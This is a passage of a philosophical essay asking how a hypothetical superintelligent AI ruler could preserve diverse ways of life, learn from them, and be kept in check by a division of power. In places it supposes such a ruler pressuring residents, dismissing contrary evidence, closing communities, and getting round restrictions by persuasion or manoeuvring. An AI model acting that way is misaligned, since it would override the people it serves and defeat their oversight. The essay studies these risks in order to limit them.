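Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in the Forethought essay that we should not expect this much agreement. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what is valuable and then pursue it. They reply that people now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology gives people more power to pursue exactly what they value, their aims may diverge. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with hardly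 any preferences left to satisfy, and someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants would find little value in it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who start from the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Superintelligent advisers could correct many mistakes of fact and logic, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think large disagreements could remain whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it or even to learn it. If there are not, people will reflect from different starting points and by different methods, with no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree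 on which of a vast number of possible experiences are best.

This is a strong argument against expecting complete agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill need complete agreement because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People choosing among more ordinary ways of life need less agreement. For example, parents with very different ideas of the good life could agree that children should not wake at night to a stranger.

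In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) try to build an approach to AI safety that does not rely on agreement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they write in their own names. They use the term Axiom of Rational Convergence for the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would settle on a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with another and still get a consistent geometry. Without the convergence axiom, the main question for AI safety becomes how people who will go on disagreeing can live together. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to adapt to their setting and keep learning from feedback, with communities helping to set the norms for the systems they use and several authorities sharing control.

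Leibo and colleagues' evidence is that many moral disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This shows that agreement is hard to reach, but it doesn't show whether people would still disagree after thousands of years of reflection with much better minds. Leibo and colleagues say that people should study this question empirically and not assume an answer. They treat coherent extrapolated volition as a search for one correct set of values, which is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to stop safely if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate.

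Leibo and colleagues also decline to assume that people will come to agree, even on questions of fact. An advocate of experiments in living cannot easily give up that assumption, because people who could never agree that children slept badly in the communal houses could learn very little from one another's trials.

Even if everyone agreed about what is good, they might still need different ways of life. The same true theory could imply that one person should live in a monastery and another should raise a large family. Their agreement could also be mistaken if they all lacked some relevant experience. Mill thought unity of opinion was desirable only if it came from the "fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions", and people who have all lived the same way have less to compare.

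If people still disagree after reflection, a trial can still teach those who share the experimenter's standards. A monk's thirty years in a monastery can help someone who hopes to be close to God, even if they mean little to a banker. In that case, though, there is no single model of flourishing that everybody would accept on reflection, and a ruler that optimised one would favour some people's standards over others'.

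## Keeping variety on purpose and learning from it

A superintelligent ruler that thought its model of flourishing might be wrong would want some people to keep living in ways the model scores low. It would have to reserve land and money for these ways of life and shield them from outside pressure, because changes in rents, taxes and job offers could end half-year work in the town even without a ban. The people living in these ways would need exit rights, meaning that they can actually leave because they know the alternatives and have the means to reach them. They would also need to publish their own accounts of how things went, and the ruler would have to let those accounts change its aims as well as its methods.

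### Steering without a destination

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for deliberate variety, which he calls political experimentalism, because he fears that one flawed set of values could become permanent. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill describes this only as more cultural and intellectual diversity, and that the only political experiment he mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China.

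A charter city has different laws from the country around it. China set up its first special economic zones in 1980, and the best known, Shenzhen, gave foreign investors and private firms more freedom than they had elsewhere in the country. Shenzhen grew rich, and the government extended many of its rules to other cities. So a powerful government can treat one place differently and learn from the results. But China's leaders were learning about methods for reaching goals they had already chosen. They wanted growth and they wanted to stay in power, and nothing that happened in Shenzhen was going to change their minds about staying in power. Schliesser notes that MacAskill passes over the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, when the army killed people in Beijing who were demanding political reform.

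MacAskill has since coined the word viatopia for a society that need not be ideal but is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. People lost in the wild can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up. MacAskill thinks a society can likewise seek things that would be useful wherever it is heading, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that it should keep a wide range of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional.

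A ruler that aimed at viatopia would always have a reason to keep the half-year workers, even if it scored them below everyone else. But MacAskill also wants viatopia's arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is a kind of lock-in. This is defensible because the arrangements are meant to let people correct mistakes, but a mistake in the arrangements themselves would be the hardest to correct.

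MacAskill wants to keep a plurality of values so that none of them becomes dominant too early. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, distinguishes this from accepting that people disagree deeply and will go on disagreeing, which would mean tolerating people who are close-minded and have no wish to explore. A ruler that reserved land only for curious, open-minded communities would keep much less variety than it thought. Other people can learn from the Amish, for example, even though the Amish do not regard their lives as experiments.

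Schliesser also objects that MacAskill's movement presumes to legislate for humanity without asking for its consent. The objection is much stronger against a ruler, whom people can't ignore the way they can ignore a philosopher's book.

### Land, money and enough people

In a 2014 blog post, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined an archipelago with enough empty islands for everyone. People who agree about how to live settle an island together and run it as they like. A central government keeps the peace, deals with harms that spread between islands, such as pollution, and ensures that children hear about the other islands and that anyone can leave. This is close to Nozick's framework, though Alexander gives the central government a larger role in protecting children.

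Liberal democracies already let people form their own communities, even though there are no spare islands to settle. *Let a thousand societies bloom* (Buterin, 2025) quotes a later piece in which Alexander asks whether this is working and observes that the average person has a church they don't attend. He explains this by saying that people are not yet rich enough to move to communities built to suit them. Buterin thinks another reason is that founding a community is hard. Founding a company is hard too, but investors have spent billions working out how to do it, and a new culture offers them no similar profit.

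A superintelligence could make people rich enough to move. It could also found new communities for them, but then the trial would mostly test its own ideas about how a community should work. Those ideas might fail in ways that only residents would notice. Buterin ran into a similar problem when he designed languages as a teenager. They were very compact for the sentences he had planned for, but took three times as long as English to say anything else.

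Buterin has tried founding a community himself. In *Why I Built Zuzalu* (2023), he observes that people choose a city for its culture, as programmers choose Berlin, but treat that culture as something they cannot change. He brought about two hundred people to Montenegro for two months in 2023 to see whether a group could create a new culture. They came from groups interested in cryptocurrency, longevity, rationalism and AI.

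Buterin counts Zuzalu as a success. Its two hundred people were enough to form subcultures, including a group that cooked hotpot and sang karaoke, and two months was long enough for people to stop behaving as if they were on holiday. He also describes problems with the temporary communities that followed. Short rentals made them expensive. A group that stays in a place for forty days has to make much of its special environment out of paper and cardboard. Organisers found it hard to involve local people except as landlords and cooks. New forms of government and legal independence had been central to the original idea, but they were often dropped because anyone who disliked how a gathering was run could start another. Over time the gatherings got shorter, smaller and more generic, until some were close to ordinary conferences.

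Buterin now wants permanent sites, though he fears these could turn into glorified coworking spaces. The ruler would have the same problem if it offered people only short leases. It would learn a good deal about their early enthusiasm but almost nothing about how well a community supports people in old age.

The communities also need enough people. Buterin points out that Longyearbyen, a town of 2,600 on the Arctic islands of Svalbard, sustains about ten restaurants, an airport, a hospital and a school. Próspera, a largely self-governing zone in Honduras, had about a hundred people when he visited, and only one restaurant within walking distance of where he stayed. A community that small may have only one child of a given age.

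If each trial needed a town of 2,600, testing all 59,049 possible societies in Gaus's example would take about 154 million people, roughly 2 percent of the world's population. The trials could all run at once instead of one after another over 18,000 years. Towns that size could test ways of arranging work, child care or worship, but they could not test everything. Longyearbyen gets its laws and most of its supplies from Norway, and no town could show how a national bureaucracy that set everyone's income would work. The ruler would also have to find volunteers, and Buterin does not expect most people to want to live in communities of this kind.

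If the ruler paid communities according to their scores, the low-scoring ones would lose their funding first, although they are the reason for having the scheme. If it paid all of them generously and indefinitely, it would learn only how people live on a generous subsidy. It could avoid most of both problems by giving each community land and a few years' support, whatever its score, so that any later failure would at least show that the community could not support itself.

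Even a well-funded community can lose its character to its surroundings. Buterin argues that some ways of life need immersion, because one person can give up sugar but cannot change what all the restaurants serve. He repeats the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's suggestion of a society that bans sugar at its border. Bhutan is instead building a city in one corner of the country to hold foreigners and towers, partly so that the rest of the country can keep its culture.

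Hanson would want much stronger insulation than this, lasting for generations. But under a superintelligent ruler, the strongest outside pressure would probably come from the ruler itself. It could talk to every resident every day, and it would believe that most of them should leave. A reasonable rule would be that it answers residents' questions truthfully but does not recruit them. Even then it would have a lot of influence, because it would choose which truths to mention.

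### Leaving, and growing up inside

Protecting a community from outside pressure makes it harder to leave, because members who know little about the outside world have less reason to go and less idea how to live there. This harms the people who stay and makes their staying weaker evidence that they like the life, as it did in the strictest American communes.

The ruler could pay people's costs when they leave. If a leaver loses $20,000, a grant of $20,000 lets her choose between the two lives on their merits, while a grant of $100,000 would draw people out of communities they like. The ruler could also guarantee her right to come back within a year or two. Leaving would then be a trial, and those who returned would have lived both ways, as Mill wanted his judges to have done. But a grant can't make up for the loss of family ties, such as when a mother stops speaking to a daughter who has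 left.

Some communities survive because leaving is hard. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court heard the case of three Amish fathers who had taken their children out of school after eighth grade, although the state required attendance until sixteen. The fathers said that high school would teach worldly values and threaten their community's survival, and the Court ruled for them. They may well have been right about the threat, but a child who leaves school at fourteen is also less prepared for life outside the community. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school, and he wanted to hear from the others.

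Asking children is worthwhile if they are old enough to answer, though they have usually learned from their parents what to want. No child consents to her upbringing, in the reserve or outside it, so the lack of consent can't justify forbidding only unusual upbringings. But it is a reason to be more careful with any practice whose effects nobody knows, because children bear the risk of a trial that adults chose.

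The ruler could insist that every child learn enough to live elsewhere and spend some time there before deciding. This would protect her, but it would also change what the trial tests. If a way of life depends on skills or habits that people acquire only by growing up in it, a child who spends half her time elsewhere will not fully acquire them. Strengthening her right to leave therefore weakens the evidence about that way of life. I see no way to avoid this tradeoff, and the child's claim seems stronger, since she has only one childhood and other people can manage with weaker evidence.

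### People as test material

A ruler that values a community as evidence has a reason to keep it unchanged, whatever its members want. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Treating them would have ended the comparison. The ruler would face the same temptation each time it invented something that a low-scoring community lacked. For example, giving farmers a cure for arthritis would ruin a study of how they age without one.

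The ruler should therefore offer the cure and accept weaker evidence. It should keep a way of life available without keeping any particular people in it, and let a community change its customs or close when its members lose interest. Buterin quotes the economist Thomas Sowell, who wrote that "cultures are not museum pieces" but the working machinery of everyday life. Buterin adds that they exist to serve their own people and not tourists. By the same reasoning, they do not exist to give a ruler something to study.

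Some ways of life are cruel to the people in them. Mill allowed experiments only at the experimenter's own risk, which rules out slavery and forced marriage. We would lose little evidence by forbidding these, because the historical record already contains more than enough. But adults may choose hardship for themselves. Monks who fast and get up at three in the morning are not victims, as long as they can stop when they want to.

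The ruler also needs a definition of cruelty that does not depend on its score. If its model counts low income and solitude as harms, every low-scoring life is harmful by definition, and the ruler will rescue people from the lives it meant to preserve. For adults, it could instead ask whether the person agreed to live that way and can stop. For children, it would need a short list of harms, such as hunger, beatings and untreated illness. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest anchoring AI systems to values that recur across many cultures, including bodily safety and the ability to form relationships. They admit that even these are not universal, so the list would be an imposition on some parents, though a much smaller one than a complete model of flourishing.

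People outside a community can have a grievance too. Schliesser quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that people's basic interest is in not being forced to take part in ends they find repugnant, more than in choosing their own. Schliesser agrees that being forced in this way is very bad, though he doesn't think it is the worst fate a person can suffer. A pacifist could object on these grounds if her taxes supported a community that trains boys to fight. But if taxpayers like her could withhold their share, the least popular ways of life, which most need protection, would lose their money. A fixed grant to every community that meets the same few conditions would at least spare her from having to endorse any of them.

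### Who picks the trials and who reports on them

A ruler that chose which communities to support would never find out which of its rejections were mistakes, so it should fill some of the places by lot. Suppose founders submit a thousand proposals for a hundred places, and the ruler fills twenty of those places by drawing at random from the nine hundred proposals it would otherwise have rejected. If six of the twenty went well, it could estimate that about 270 of the nine hundred would have gone well. With only twenty trials, the true number could be anywhere from about 110 to 490, but even 110 mistaken rejections would be worth knowing about.

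A lottery does not help if all the proposals are alike. Founders who plan their communities with the ruler's advice may all propose variations on the ruler's own ideas. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research by Sorensen and others in which the usual training to make language models helpful and safe also made their answers less varied and less like the range of human answers. They want different groups to shape different models from the start, so that the models are not all given the same values. Founders could then get advice from an AI that the ruler had not trained, or they could plan without AI advice.

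The reports have to come from the participants, because a ruler that runs a trial and also writes it up is in Robert Owen's position. The ruler should not rely on a community's official statements either. Buterin mentions Enron, the American energy company that listed integrity and respect among its values and collapsed in a fraud. Former members, children who have grown up and people who failed to get in will know things that a charter leaves out.

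At first, they should write their reports without using the ruler's categories. A questionnaire about health, income, friendship and satisfaction would not show that the half-year workers mostly value having nobody to answer to in January. The reports should also go directly to other communities, so that people can learn from them even if the ruler does not.

It is harder to get residents to speak candidly. A resident whose housing depends on the ruler may hesitate to criticise it, and anonymity would do little to protect her from a superintelligence that could recognise her style from two sentences. She would need some assurance that criticism cannot harm her, and it is not obvious who besides the ruler could give it.

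### Letting results change the aim

A ruler could collect excellent reports and use them only to raise the scores it already cares about. To avoid this, it could announce beforehand which results would count as evidence against its scoring. In the town, full-time work scored 70 and half-year work 65. The ruler could promise to revise its scoring if most people who had lived both ways for several years, and could afford either, preferred the half-year life.

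If the ruler also decided whether the condition had been met, it could usually find an excuse, such as that the people who preferred half-year work were nostalgic or unusually lazy. So someone else should judge, perhaps an assembly of the town's residents chosen by lot. Laukkonen and colleagues propose assemblies like this to set out a group's values and disagreements, not to reach a worldwide consensus. They also want groups to be free to "fork and exit", copying an AI's rules and changing the copy for themselves.

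A movement could exploit a rule like this to capture the ruler, by sending ten thousand members into a community to report that they had never been happier. Repeating the trial elsewhere, with people who had not volunteered out of loyalty, would catch some of this manipulation. The ruler should probably also change its aims slowly, and keep the old version in case the new one turns out worse.

AI developers have begun to let the public influence what their systems aim at. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a thousand people to draft principles for a language model. The resulting model was less biased on several measures and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but rejected some suggestions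 as too risky. Both projects collected opinions about how AI should behave. Experiments in living would add lessons from how people's lives had gone, which neither project was designed to gather.

Human agency is one of five central values in the latest Model Spec, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage directly relevant to a superintelligent ruler, which warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". The model may point out what a user might regret, but should not treat its prediction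 of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This would rule out much of what coherent extrapolated volition requires of an AI.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith with contributions from others. They use "good values" to mean care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. They expect parts of the document to look misguided later and intend to revise it. They also ask Claude not to undermine human oversight for now, because training is imperfect and may have given it bad values that nobody has noticed.

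Both documents are about assistants that work for people, not rulers. In them, two leading developers reject, at least on paper, the idea that an AI should apply one account of the good life to everyone. But the companies write the documents and decide when to change them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's revision removed passages in which it asked its models to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI had classed these as style guidance, but he thinks they were much more than that. A user who disagreed with such a change could complain or switch to another company's model, but under a single ruler she could only complain.

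Laukkonen and colleagues would give users more power than this. They argue that a central authority might make AI safe, but that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, because the knowledge this requires is local and scattered. They imagine a market in which a parent buys a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from a charity, or an online community sets the norms for its AI agents. Sixteen researchers signed the paper, including people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity.

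The argument owes a good deal to Hayek and is about as strong as his. It shows why one authority would miss a lot, but not that a market in AI personalities would find what the authority missed. Ten families with identical flats and jobs may have ten differently tuned assistants and still live in much the same way. A parent who buys the package is also choosing for a child. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that governments could define broad flourishing outcomes and license private regulators to pursue them, which would leave a central authority partly in charge of defining flourishing.

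### Permission or a division of power

Everything so far depends on the ruler being willing to keep the arrangement going. Suppose the ruler has a 2 percent chance each year of closing a given community. The chance that the community lasts thirty years is then 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, so nearly half of the trials that need thirty years would never finish. The ruler would be most likely to close the communities it was most confident were bad, so if it was wrong about them, nobody would find out.

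Residents would also behave differently if they expected their community to close. Few people would plant an orchard or raise children in a place that might be gone next year, so many trials would become short gatherings like the ones that disappointed Buterin.

He wants host countries to keep some influence over self-governing zones, perhaps by moderately raising or lowering their privileges, but to lose the power to cancel those privileges suddenly. His worry is illustrated by Honduras, which passed a law allowing zones like Próspera in 2013 and repealed it in 2022. The country's supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating and claimed nearly $11 billion in compensation. But an elected congress had voted for the repeal, and many Hondurans had never wanted the zones. If the original grant had been irrevocable, one government would have bound all its successors.

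A superintelligent ruler's promise not to interfere is only as reliable as its reasons for keeping it. To make an arrangement that the ruler could not cancel, other people, or AI systems that answer to them, would need enough land, energy, computing power and legal authority to refuse its orders. The AI would then no longer have final authority, so it would not be a ruler in the full sense. People would probably have to divide power this way before any one system became far more capable than the rest, because afterwards that system could get round most restrictions by persuasion or manoeuvring. OpenAI professes a similar aim in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says it does not want the benefits or control of AI to belong to a few.

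History gives some support to dividing power. Schliesser complains that MacAskill's account of abolition dwells on moral entrepreneurs such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay and never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Lincoln, though MacAskill does say that a full account would cover the resistance of enslaved people. Planters who ignored what freed workers said had to take notice when the workers left the cane fields. People who can refuse to cooperate do not have to rely on persuading a ruler, who might be unmoved by even eloquent reports.

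The case for a single ruler is strongest where one community's mistake could kill everybody. Suppose a thousand independent communities each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then about 1 percent per year and 63 percent over a century. Such a catastrophe would destroy far more knowledge than enforcing uniformity could.

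Buterin's answer to critics of zones is that small trials keep harm small. He would rather see a radical "peacefully make something small in a corner somewhere" than take over a country on the strength of a podcast. This is persuasive for bad schools and foolish currencies, where a few thousand people suffer and everyone else learns from it. It does not work for viruses, because they spread beyond the place where the trial is held. Buterin lists recklessly building superintelligent AI among the dangers of large organisations, but he also expects that eventually anyone will be able to do it.

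A ruler could also protect people from local tyrants. If a community's leaders won't let people leave, someone has to be strong enough to overrule them, and Alexander's central government exists largely to do this. Independent powers may also fight, or copy one another's methods to avoid falling behind, which would reduce variety even without a ruler. Schliesser finds this tension in MacAskill, who worries that a world government would make everyone alike and credits military rivalry with useful inventions, but elsewhere warns that a war between great powers could end humanity.

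Dividing power permanently among the communities that exist at the time would be another form of lock-in. Groups that formed a century later would find all the land taken. Some land would have to stay in common ownership for founders of new communities, under rules that no single holder could change.

Preventing catastrophe and guaranteeing exit require much narrower powers than arranging society does. A shared inspectorate could have authority to stop physical dangers to outsiders and to free people who are kept from leaving. Beyond the short list of harms, it would have no authority over how anyone works, worships or brings up children. It would have to show its evidence to a court it did not control, and it could close a laboratory but not the town around it. If it prevented 99 percent of the catastrophes in the example, the risk over a century would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent.

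Detection is the weak point. Inspectors may need to see almost everything that happens in a private laboratory to find a dangerous virus there, and an AI that sees almost everything in every town has much of what it would need to rule them. Communities could reduce this danger, but not eliminate it, by having several rival systems do the inspecting, each limited to particular equipment and materials. They will have to accept more inspection as it becomes cheaper to make something that could kill millions.
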